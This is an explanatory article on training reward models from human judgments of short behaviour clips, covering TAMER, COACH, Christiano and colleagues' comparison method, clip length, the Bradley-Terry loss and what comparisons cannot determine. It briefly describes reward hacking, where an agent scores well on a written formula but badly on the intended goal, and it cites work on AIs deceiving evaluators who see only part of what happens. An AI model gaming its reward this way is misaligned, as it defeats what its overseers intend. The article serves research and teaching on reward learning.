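# Training a reward model from human judgments of short behaviour clips: the method, the cost of labels and the errors of evaluators

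## Why people judge an agent's behaviour instead of writing its reward

Learning from human preferences trains an AI system whose goal nobody has written down. People watch short clips of the system's behaviour, usually in pairs, and pick the better one. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and the system uses those predictions as the score it learns to raise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method to train simulated robots and systems that play Atari games.

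The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the last few frames of a game, and responds with an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from observations, and a trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one run. In the standard set-up, the environment also returns a number, called the reward, after each action. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards over time, usually giving later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones.

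The reward alone defines the agent's task. Ideally it would equal the true reward, the score that measures what people want from the behaviour, whether or not anyone can write it down. A video game's score is often an adequate reward, but a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg has no such score. Christiano and colleagues note that someone would have to compute the robot's reward from its sensors. A simple formula that roughly captures the task often produces reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the formula but badly on the true reward.

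A backflip shows the difficulty on a small scale. The agent here is Hopper, a simulated robot with a single leg. Anyone can see whether Hopper has done a backflip, but turning that into a formula is another matter. For comparison with their own method, the researchers behind OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) spent two hours writing a reward by hand and arrived at this:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × push + 0.05 × backslide)

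Backroll is the speed of backward rotation, height is the height of the body, push measures how hard the motors drive the joints in the direction they are already turning, and backslide is backward speed. An agent trained on this formula does flip, but OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip of an agent trained on about 900 human comparisons, which one person made in less than an hour. The formula mainly rewards spinning and has no term for landing on the foot, whereas the agent trained on human judgments learned to land upright and flip again.

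This example covers only one task, and the researchers who wrote the reward formula also supplied the comparisons and judged how elegant the results were. Another two hours of work on the formula might have closed the gap. The example is therefore better evidence of what makes a reward hard to write than of how hard it is.

### Three ways to convey a goal

A person can write a reward, demonstrate the behaviour, or judge what the agent does. To write a reward, the person must translate the goal into quantities the agent's sensors can measure and foresee how an agent could score well without doing the task.

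Demonstration requires someone who can perform the task. The agent then either copies the demonstration (imitation learning) or infers a reward that would explain it and trains on that reward (inverse reinforcement learning). Demonstrating is difficult for a robot like Hopper, whose body is unlike any person's. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) adds that many robots have more motors than simple controls can handle, and that some tasks, such as flying a simulated helicopter, need an expert at the controls.

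To judge behaviour, a person only has to recognise when it is good. Someone who could never fly a helicopter can still see that one is flying badly, and doesn't need to know why. For this reason, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, call comparing two runs the least demanding of the three options. But each comparison provides only about one bit of information, whereas a demonstration shows a good run step by step.

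### Coaching one action at a time

In much of the earlier work on judgment, the person acts as a coach who watches the agent live and reacts to individual actions. In Knox and Stone's system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the coach presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent maintains a model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the signal the coach would give for action a in situation s. At each step, if the coach has given a new signal, the software adjusts the model to reduce the error in its prediction. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged, since the coach may not be watching. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

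An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise reward over the long run, but TAMER looks only one step ahead. Knox and Stone reason that this is enough because the human trainer has already considered the long-term consequences. A Tetris player who sees the agent place a piece badly disapproves at once, because of the trouble it will cause later. The agent therefore avoids one of the harder problems in reinforcement learning, which is working out which of many past actions earned a late reward.

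In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge each action. To allow for human reaction time, TAMER spread each feedback signal over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before it.

Tetris agents trained by nine people cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game, while the self-taught programs in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared five or fewer at that stage. The best of those programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, the TAMER agents, trained by nineteen coaches, led for the first five attempts, after which a well-tuned self-taught agent performed about as well. Coaching therefore helped agents learn faster but did not raise the level they could eventually reach.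 The coaches did not need to be experts, and at least a quarter of them on each task could not program.

TAMER treats each signal as a sample of a fixed quantity, how good the action is in that situation. Knox and Stone suspected that coaches raise their standards as the agent improves, but they had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They recruited online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. The workers rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward), but the researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour, so the ratings had no effect on it. In the third and last run, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. Workers rated the first step of that route differently depending on what their dog had done before. Those who had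 twice watched it go through the forbidden cells gave the step 9.8 on average, while those who had already seen the roundabout route twice gave it −18.3 and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues built this into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It treats the coach's signal as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

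Q is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V is what it can expect if it follows its current policy from the start. The advantage, Q minus V, is positive when the action is better than what the agent usually does. Suppose there are three actions, one bad, one middling and one best. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the middling action has a positive advantage when the agent nearly always picks the bad one, but a negative advantage once the agent has learned to pick the best one. The advantage of an action falls to zero as the agent adopts it fully, so a coach can stop praising it.

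Many reinforcement learning algorithms already adjust the policy in proportion to an estimate of the advantage. COACH puts the coach's signal, f, in the place of that estimate:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, α is the size of the learning step, and π(s, a) is the probability that the policy picks action a in situation s. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged.

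One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the coach taught in stages. With TAMER, after the coach had given many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, a single further reward could make the robot drive off. TAMER treated that one small signal as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying still, which left moving forward with the higher estimate, whereas under COACH any praise strengthens the action.

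The dog experiment clearly shows that feedback depends on the current policy, as COACH assumes, but the advantage is at best an approximation of how. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet the workers marked it down by 18 points. Tests with a program as the coach support the same conclusion, since each algorithm did best on the kind of feedback it assumes. TAMER did slightly better when the program rated actions on a fixed scale. When the feedback followed the advantage, COACH did much better, and 29% of TAMER's runs never improved. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback, and proposed a variant with a proof that it converges. The allowance for the coach's reaction time also needs care. The robot's coach needed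 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports success with just over a second for a different task and different coaches.

Live coaching is hopeless when too much happens at once. In 2010 Judah, Roy and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, moved the coach from the live game to a replay. Their agent commanded five soldiers against five opponents in Wargus, a real-time strategy game. The user watched a battle, scrolled back and forth through it, and marked any of the available actions as good or bad, including actions the soldiers had not taken. Between these sessions the agent practised on its own. The software then looked for a policy that did well on a weighted mix of two things: the reward earned in practice, and agreement with the user's marks. For each marked situation it measured agreement as

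log(1 + p(good) − p(bad))

where p(good) and p(bad) are the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions marked good and bad. It tried eleven different weightings and kept whichever fought best.

An agent with no human help was still roughly level with its opponents after 500 practice battles. When the researchers added marks from four users, between 33 and 115 from each, every agent won comfortably after 100 practice battles. In the live study, however, nine of the ten users reached a solid winning margin with a version that learned from marks alone, and only six did with the version that also practised. Users of the practising version had to wait while it practised, most gave only about half as many marks, and some grew frustrated when practice seemed to undo their advice. Practice also relied on a hand-written reward for damage dealt and received, so the marks supplemented that reward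 without fully replacing it.

### A learned stand-in for the person

TAMER and COACH learn only while a coach is giving feedback, which is tolerable when a robot needs two minutes of training. Deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a deep neural network, needs far more experience than a coach could watch, let alone respond to action by action. Christiano and colleagues put the requirement at hundreds or thousands of hours, and even the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated time.

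A person judges a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and a neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. The agent can then train against the reward model for as long as it needs, as fast as the computer allows. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes this as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour. With people judging less than 1% of the agent's experience, Christiano and colleagues came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on their simulated robots, though less consistently on Atari games.

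TAMER also learned a model of the person, but a TAMER agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval, which works only if the coach has thought through the consequences. With a reward model, the agent maximises the sum of predicted rewards over time. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm works out which early actions lead to good behaviour later, so the person only has to recognise good behaviour when it appears. Comparing clips may also reduce the problem seen in the dog experiment. A coach whose standards have risen will give the same action a lower mark than before, but the higher standard applies equally to both clips in a pair.

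Learning from comparisons also predates 2017. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) tested it on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. Swarm robotics motivated the work, because there the goal applies to the whole swarm and the expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor show it what to do. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) aimed to reduce the number of questions put to the expert. The agent performs one complete run, and the expert says whether it beats the best run so far. The software describes each run by the share of time the robot spent in each of a set of typical situations. It then fits a weight to each situation so that the weighted totals reproduce the expert's rankings. It picks the next run to show by estimating how much the expert's answer could improve on the current best.

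On Mountain Car and a simulated problem of setting cancer drug doses, about 15 rankings were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning that started from an expert demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning was still faster where a demonstration existed, needing about seven rounds on Mountain Car and two on the dosing problem. The "expert" in these tests was a program applying a fixed rule, so the results provide little evidence of how people would cope with the questions. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) partly addresses this with a system that compares pairs of solutions and allows for the user's possibly limited competence.

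A whole run gives an expert a lot to judge, and Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag noted in 2012 that the expert might like or dislike it because of some fragment. In the same year Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked about fragments directly in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their agent shows the expert two short runs that begin from the same state, and the expert picks the one closer to the desired behaviour. The runs are typically ten steps long, or a few seconds of riding in a bicycle-balancing task. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the run that stays nearer to it, so their software estimates that policy instead of learning a reward. It gives priority to pairs of runs that differ clearly or whose comparison would change its estimate most. In the experiments a program again stood in for the expert,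 and on Mountain Car 50 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 500 random ones.

Christiano and colleagues took the general approach from Akrour's group and the short clips from Wilson's. They collected judgments from real people and dropped the requirement that both clips start from the same state, because complex environments offer no easy way to reset the agent to an arbitrary point. The earlier systems had relied on hand-chosen features and on problems with few moving parts. Robots with dozens of joints and games played from the screen required a neural network as the reward model, and training it took far more comparisons. Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many as Akrour's group, but the human time grew less than tenfold because each clip lasted only a second or two.

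## What evaluators are shown and what they are asked

An evaluator, the person who judges the agent's behaviour, usually sees it in clips, which are short pieces of a trajectory. The evaluator watches a clip as a video, while the reward model receives it as a sequence of observations and actions. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, clips of simulated robots lasted 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot), and clips of Atari games lasted 1.7 seconds (25 steps). A video can leave out things that a reward formula includes. The usual formulas for these robots penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues dropped that penalty from the tasks because evaluators can't see torques in a video.

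The quickest judgment to give is a good-or-bad mark on a single clip, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on a chatbot, but it can't distinguish between two good clips. A numerical rating of a single clip shows how good it is and roughly how much better or worse it is than others. However, the evaluator has to use the scale consistently over hundreds of clips, including some that are better or worse than any they had seen when they settled on it.

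A comparison needs no scale, because the evaluator only picks the better of two clips, but the reward model then learns only how clips rank. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) that an evaluator faced with two poor clips can at best call them equal, and cannot mark both as poor. People who compare the outputs of language models often also grade how much better one is, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert's textbook on language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some early projects used an eight-grade scale of this kind but kept only the winner for training.

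An evaluator can also give a reason for a choice, often from a fixed list, which helps to identify the difference that mattered. In a written critique, the evaluator can describe a fault that isn't on any list. Critiques take the most time to write, and developers need a way to turn the text into a training signal.

### Two clips and four answers

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to compare pairs of clips. They described each task in a sentence or two and showed the contractors several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. The contractors used the arrow keys to choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The software counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards a "can't tell". In a task where the agent balances a pendulum, the researchers told the contractors to expect many ties between fallen pendulums and many "can't tells" when the pendulum was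 off the side of the screen.

The general instruction was to "select the one in which better things happen" and to decide only on events "you actually witness in the clip". A short guide then defined "better" for each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the contractors first compared how far the robot's centre moved to the right, counting movement to the left as "worse than not moving at all". If the two clips were about equal, they chose the one with the higher centre. For Ant, a four-legged robot, they first checked whether the robot was upright, and compared speed to the right only if both robots were upright or neither was.

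These guides describe goals in words. An order of priorities doesn't need the weights that the hand-written backflip formula needed for every term. The evaluator decides what counts as "roughly tied", and the reward model is trained to output numbers that reproduce those choices. Some of the guidance was still quite exact. In Reacher, where a robot arm should stay close to a target, the contractors had to rank a clip in which the arm kept an intermediate distance throughout above one in which it was near for a while and far for a while. A penalty that matches this ranking has to grow faster than the distance.

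Changing the wording of the instructions can change the task. In the guide for the driving game Enduro, the researchers told evaluators to favour passing as many cars as possible. In a second version, they told evaluators to favour staying level with the other cars, and they used this goal to train an agent that stayed level for much of the game.

On the standard tasks, the contractors were applying a goal that the researchers had already put into words. Their results are good evidence that people can apply a stated goal to short videos, but weaker evidence about goals that nobody can state. The backflip is the better test of those.

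Later experiments kept much of this format. In *S-EPOA* (2024), evaluators watched 1.5-second clips and judged a walking robot first on whether it was upright and then on its speed. In *STAIR* (2025), they watched clips of about one second and could pick either clip or answer "indistinguishable". These options don't distinguish between two clips that are equally good and two that the evaluator can't make sense of. In both projects the researchers were the evaluators.

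### Comparisons against scores

Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons mainly because they found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them, especially on the robot tasks. They also tested whether the choice matters when the judgments contain no errors, using synthetic labels from a program that knows the true reward. The program either compared two clips or reported a clip's exact total reward, and the reward model learned to predict whichever it received.

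On the robot tasks, with 700 labels per run, comparisons worked much better than scores, even though the exact totals of two clips show which is better and by how much. The researchers think this is probably because rewards vary greatly in size, which makes it hard to train a network to match the numbers, while predicting which of two totals is larger is easier. On Atari they had limited every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so size hardly mattered. There, comparisons and scores gave clearly different results, but neither was consistently better.

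The test measures how well a network learns from each kind of label. The claim that people compare clips more consistently than they score them is based on the researchers' experience with their own tasks.

It is also possible to learn from scores without matching their size. Kharyal and colleagues use only the order of the ratings. At each training step their software draws one clip from each rating class (say bad, neutral and good), ranks these clips by the total reward the model predicts for them, and adjusts the model to reduce

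loss = (1/n) × Σ (predicted rank − rating)²

where n is the number of classes. If three clips have the ratings 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ranks change in jumps, which gives a learning algorithm no slope to follow, so the software uses a smoothed version of them.

Kharyal and colleagues compared this method with three methods that learn from comparisons and an older one that learns from ratings. With the same number of synthetic labels, it reached higher final rewards than any of the others in four of six simulated robot tasks. A person would also have less to watch for each label, since a rating covers one clip and a comparison covers two. But the method also had its own way of choosing clips and timing the questions, so the form of the label may not explain the whole difference.

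They then asked eight people to rate clips of Reacher and Hopper on scales of their own choosing. The participants used between 4 and 12 grades, and often gave different grades to clips with similar true rewards. Agents trained on these ratings nevertheless did only slightly worse than agents trained on synthetic ratings. In a survey, participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study shows that people can give useful ratings, but not whether they would have done better with comparisons, because nobody was asked to compare pairs of clips.

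### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames in place of clips, but only for the robots, because their Atari reward model needs several consecutive frames as input. The results differed greatly, and they estimated that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same performance. The labels in this test were synthetic, so the difference can't have come from people misreading a still picture. With human evaluators, such misreadings would probably widen the gap.

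Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Each comparison yields one answer however long the clips are, and the answer doesn't show which part of a clip led to it. The amount the reward model learns per hour of a person's time matters most in practice. With very short clips, evaluators needed a while just to understand the situation, so shortening a clip further saved little time. With longer clips, the time per answer rose roughly in line with the length. Christiano and colleagues tried to find the shortest length at which this rise had begun.

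Assmus, Zhang and Ying analyse a related trade-off in *SP3O* (2026), for an algorithm that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. They assume that an evaluator's answer reflects the rewards in the clip plus a guess at what the agent will earn afterwards. The error in estimating how good the policy is then stays, with probability 1 − δ, below

1/(1 − γ) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

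L is the length of a clip in steps, N is the total number of steps the evaluator watches, and ν is the largest possible error in the guess. The discount on later rewards is γ, which is below 1. The square-root term grows with L because the same viewing time yields fewer clips. The term with ν shrinks as L grows because the guess then concerns a later future, which is discounted more heavily. Increasing N reduces only the square-root term, so the best clip length grows with N.

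In tests on a simulated running robot, Assmus and colleagues tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six budgets, and the best length rose with the budget. But their evaluator was a program that answered each question 50 times, which would be impractical with people. The program also needed no time to understand what was going on, whereas the time people needed for this guided the choice of clip length in 2017.

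The right clip length also depends on the task. Kharyal and colleagues found 50-step clips of Hopper too short to judge, so they showed evaluators clips of up to 200 steps. They avoided much longer clips because these tend to make reward learning harder.

### What happens outside the clip

Because evaluators were to judge only what happens in the clip, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to treat an Atari clip that began just after the agent had died as average play. A clip that showed the death, or might contain a frame of it, counted as definitely bad. They also told contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so an agent earned no credit for having more lives left or being on a later level.

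In Qbert, a game in which the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, while agents trained on synthetic labels eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. The synthetic labels came from a program that compared clips of the same length using the game's points, so the clips held enough information for a judge with access to the points. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert can confuse people. The results fit that explanation, but only one run used human labels, and mistakes or disagreements among the contractors could have had the same effect.

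Other behaviour does harm only after the clip ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only damage in either clip, so the 2017 rule favours the car that is about to crash. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the car that escapes.

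They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When every action has a predictable result,

regret = V\*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V\*(end))

V\* is the total reward that a perfect agent could still earn from a given situation. The car heading for the wall has high regret because its V\*(end) is low. The escaping car has no regret if it drove as well as possible. In a test by Knox and colleagues, online workers chose between short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Regret predicted their choices better than the sum of rewards did, and reward models built on regret led to better policies.

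Christiano and colleagues model a preference between two clips as depending on the rewards summed over each clip. If evaluators look past the end of a clip, the learned reward will include their forecasts. If they don't look ahead, they have almost nothing to judge in some tasks. In chess, where only the result counts, every pair of clips from the middle of a game would be a tie.

The wording of the question can affect how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked groups of nine people different questions about paths on a similar grid. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards the sum of rewards by a small but statistically significant amount. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them towards regret, but the shift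 was not statistically significant.

Training had a stronger effect. In groups of ten, people who learned to calculate one of the two quantities gave answers significantly closer to it. When other groups trained on one game and then judged a different one, only the training in summed rewards had a significant effect on their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. Yet in the new game, people with no such training followed regret more closely than the trained group followed the sum of rewards. A rule like the one from 2017 therefore seems to conflict with how people naturally judge, at least in these small puzzles.

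Evaluators who can see each clip's score may still prefer the lower-scoring one. In the user study of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could see each clip's total reward above the video, as a reference for ambiguous pairs. In some comparisons most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because movement that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect.

### Asking for a reason

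An evaluator who only compares two clips doesn't indicate which of their many differences decided the answer. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers behind the Atari and robot experiments, told The Register in 2017 that people might convey more in less time by using language or by pointing at the parts of the screen that show good behaviour (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*).

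Simulations give some support to the idea. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six forms of feedback in ten environments, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and descriptions. Descriptions, which attach a value to a kind of situation and action instead of to a particular clip, generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. But a program wrote the descriptions by sorting the data into 10,000 groups and giving each group its average true reward, and a person who could do the same would have little need for a reward model.

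Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) made a more modest addition in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, asking human evaluators to give reasons for their choices. A simulated robot had to drive across rough ground to a goal and avoid obstacles. The evaluator watched two runs with the same start, goal and obstacles, picked the better one, and ticked one or more reasons, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The researchers collected 350 of these answers and used 90% for training.

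Their reward model has two outputs that share a hidden layer. One is the reward for each step, and the other is the probability of each reason for the preferred run. Training reduces

loss = comparison error + 0.2 × reason error + 0.001 × regularisation

The regularisation term penalises large rewards and abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next, and uses no input from the evaluator. The reasons evaluators tick affect the reward only through the shared layer. A tick beside "safe clearance" encourages that layer to represent clearance, but the comparisons determine how much clearance affects the reward.

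Nayak and colleagues then trained the robot on a hand-written task reward plus the learned reward multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2. They measured how often the robot reached the goal without a collision. Three annotators also judged pairs of runs without knowing which policy had produced each run.

| Reward model trained with | Success (weight 0.1) | Preferred by annotators (weight 0.1) | Success (weight 0.2) | Preferred by annotators (weight 0.2) |
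|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to comparisons roughly doubled the annotators' preference at the lower weight and nearly tripled it at the higher one. But adding regularisation instead, which requires no human effort, did at least as well. With regularisation in place, adding reasons left the annotators' preference almost unchanged, while success rose by about 3 points at the lower weight and fell by about 8 at the higher one. Combining comparisons, reasons and regularisation kept the robot furthest from obstacles at both weights, though at the lower weight the results varied too much for the difference to mean much.

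Much of the benefit of reasons may therefore have come from stabilising a reward model trained on very few labels, which regularisation can do without extra work from evaluators. Reasons are also useful because a model that predicts why a person would prefer a run is easier to inspect. Nayak and colleagues did not measure how long reasons take to give, or what evaluators would achieve by spending that time on more comparisons, and both affect whether reasons are worth the extra effort.

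## How comparisons become a reward model

An evaluator judges whole clips, but a reinforcement learning agent needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues therefore use a neural network that takes one observation and action and outputs one number, the predicted reward for that step. For the simulated robots, the network is small, with two layers of 64 units. For Atari, it takes the last four frames of the screen, and the researchers blacked out the score display so that the network couldn't read the points. Training fits the step-by-step rewards so that their totals over each clip explain which clips people chose.

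### From two totals to a loss

The software first adds up the predicted rewards over each clip to get the totals R₁ and R₂. Christiano and colleagues apply no discount within a clip, which amounts to assuming that evaluators don't care whether something good happens early or late.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, then turns the totals into the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

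P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, since dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)). Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how likely each is to win.

Finally, the software compares this probability with the evaluator's answer. It records the answer as two weights, μ₁ and μ₂, which are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip and 0 and 1 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the answers, summed over all the labels. For one label it is

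loss = −(μ₁ × log P + μ₂ × log(1 − P))

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the predicted totals are 2 and 1. Then P is 0.731. The loss is 0.313 if the evaluator chose the first clip and 1.313 if they chose the second, so an unexpected answer costs more and changes the network more.

A clip's total reward is the sum of its steps' rewards, so each label pushes the reward of every step in a clip in the same direction and by the same amount. A kind of step that appears often in preferred clips and rarely in rejected ones gradually gets a high reward, even though no evaluator has judged it on its own.

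For a tie, both weights are 0.5. The loss is then lowest when the two totals are equal, so training on a tie draws them together. In Atari games where points are rare, often neither clip scored, and the program that supplied synthetic labels recorded a tie. Christiano and colleagues note that ties are still quite informative for the reward model, as long as they aren't too common. The software drops "can't tell" answers because an evaluator who can't make out a clip has given no evidence about its value. If these answers were counted as ties, comparing an upright pendulum with one that had swung off the screen could teach the network that the two were equally good.

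### Allowing for mistakes

In the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between two clips widens. With totals of 10 and 0, the formula expects a person to choose the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real people press the wrong key or lose concentration however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, and half of those random answers favour each clip:

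P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

In the example with totals of 2 and 1, the probability falls from 0.731 to 0.708, and the loss if the evaluator chose the first clip rises from 0.313 to 0.345.

The difference is much larger when the network is confident. P′ can't rise above 0.95 or fall below 0.05, so no label can add more than −log 0.05, or about 3, to the loss. If someone presses the wrong key when the totals are 10 and 0, the loss under the plain formula is 10. It would fall by almost a full point for every point the network took off the gap, so one slip could change the rewards a lot. With the 10% assumption, the loss is 3 and narrowing the gap by a point reduces it by only about 0.001, so the slip has almost no effect.

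A drawback of the same arithmetic is that a correct label has little effect on a network that is confidently wrong. Christiano and colleagues report that early experiments favoured the assumption, but they kept it in all their published tests of individual components, so its separate contribution is unknown.

### Guarding against overfitting

A neural network trained on a few hundred labels can easily memorise the answers instead of learning what people like. Christiano and colleagues usually trained three networks, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. They drew the samples with replacement, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. They then put the three outputs on a common scale and averaged them, which reduces the effect of any one network's peculiarities. They also used disagreement among the networks to help choose which clips to show people next.

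For each network the researchers held out a fraction 1/e of the data, or about 37%, to check its predictions on comparisons it hadn't been trained on. They also used regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and automatically adjusted its strength to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. A higher ratio suggests that the network is memorising the training comparisons, and a lower one suggests that the penalty is limiting what it can learn. On Atari they added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them.

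The software shifts the rewards to an average of zero and rescales them to a fixed spread before the agent receives them. The researchers could choose whatever spread suited the learning algorithm, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. They could also choose the average, because the comparisons don't determine it.

### What comparisons cannot determine

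Adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the total for each 25-step Atari clip by 125 points. The gap between any two such clips stays the same, and so does the predicted answer to every comparison. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't reveal the change, however many are collected.

The shift is harmless if every run lasts equally long, but it can change the best policy if lengths vary. Knox and colleagues give the example of a task in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is 2 points too high throughout, the agent instead gains 1 point per step, and its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In their experiments with tasks of this kind, learning from sums of rewards failed badly until they added a workaround. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the ends of episodes from the agent or replacing them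 with penalties. Their stated reason was that an episode's ending reveals information about the task, but Knox and colleagues suspect that the general practice of fixing run lengths is partly a response to this problem.

Even with ideal data, some uncertainty remains. Imagine that researchers could ask about every pair of complete runs, often enough to know exactly how frequently people prefer each one. They could then turn the Bradley-Terry formula around:

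R₁ − R₂ = log(P / (1 − P))

If the probability that a person prefers one run to another is 0.731, the first run's total reward is 1 higher. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that these differences determine every run's total reward up to a constant shared by all runs. This is enough to identify the best policy, because adding the same constant to every total doesn't change their ranking. The result assumes that people see everything that matters, and can fail when they see only part of what happens.

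The rewards of individual steps remain open. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which changes leave comparisons of complete runs untouched. The main one is potential shaping:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Φ assigns a number to each situation, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose there is no discount and an agent walks through a doorway to a goal worth 10 points. If Φ is 4 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere, the agent earns 4 points for entering the doorway and 6 for reaching the goal. An agent that enters and turns back gains 4 points and then loses them. Every total is the same as it would be without Φ, as long as no run ends in the doorway.

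Comparisons between shorter clips can determine more about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between clips of every length, including a single step against no clip, would determine the reward of every step that can occur. No evaluator could sensibly make such comparisons, and the proof assumes unlimited data and mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

Evaluators' mistakes can help the software estimate how much better one outcome is than another. Consider a gamble from Knox and colleagues' paper, in which an agent can refuse and get 0, or accept and have an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. An evaluator who compares outcomes and never errs will rank winning above refusing and refusing above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the agent should refuse the gamble if the prize is 9 and accept it if the prize is 11. If the evaluator sometimes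 errs, and does so more often when two outcomes are close in value, the software can use the frequency of errors to estimate the prize.

Comparisons also provide no evidence about events that can't happen in the training environment. If developers train a reward model in a simulation and then use it in a very different setting, its output depends on how the network happens to generalise.

### Do people add up rewards?

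These calculations all assume that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues compared this assumption with the alternative that people judge by regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. They used their delivery game, in which a vehicle moves on a 10 × 10 grid. It loses reward with each move, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, such as anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

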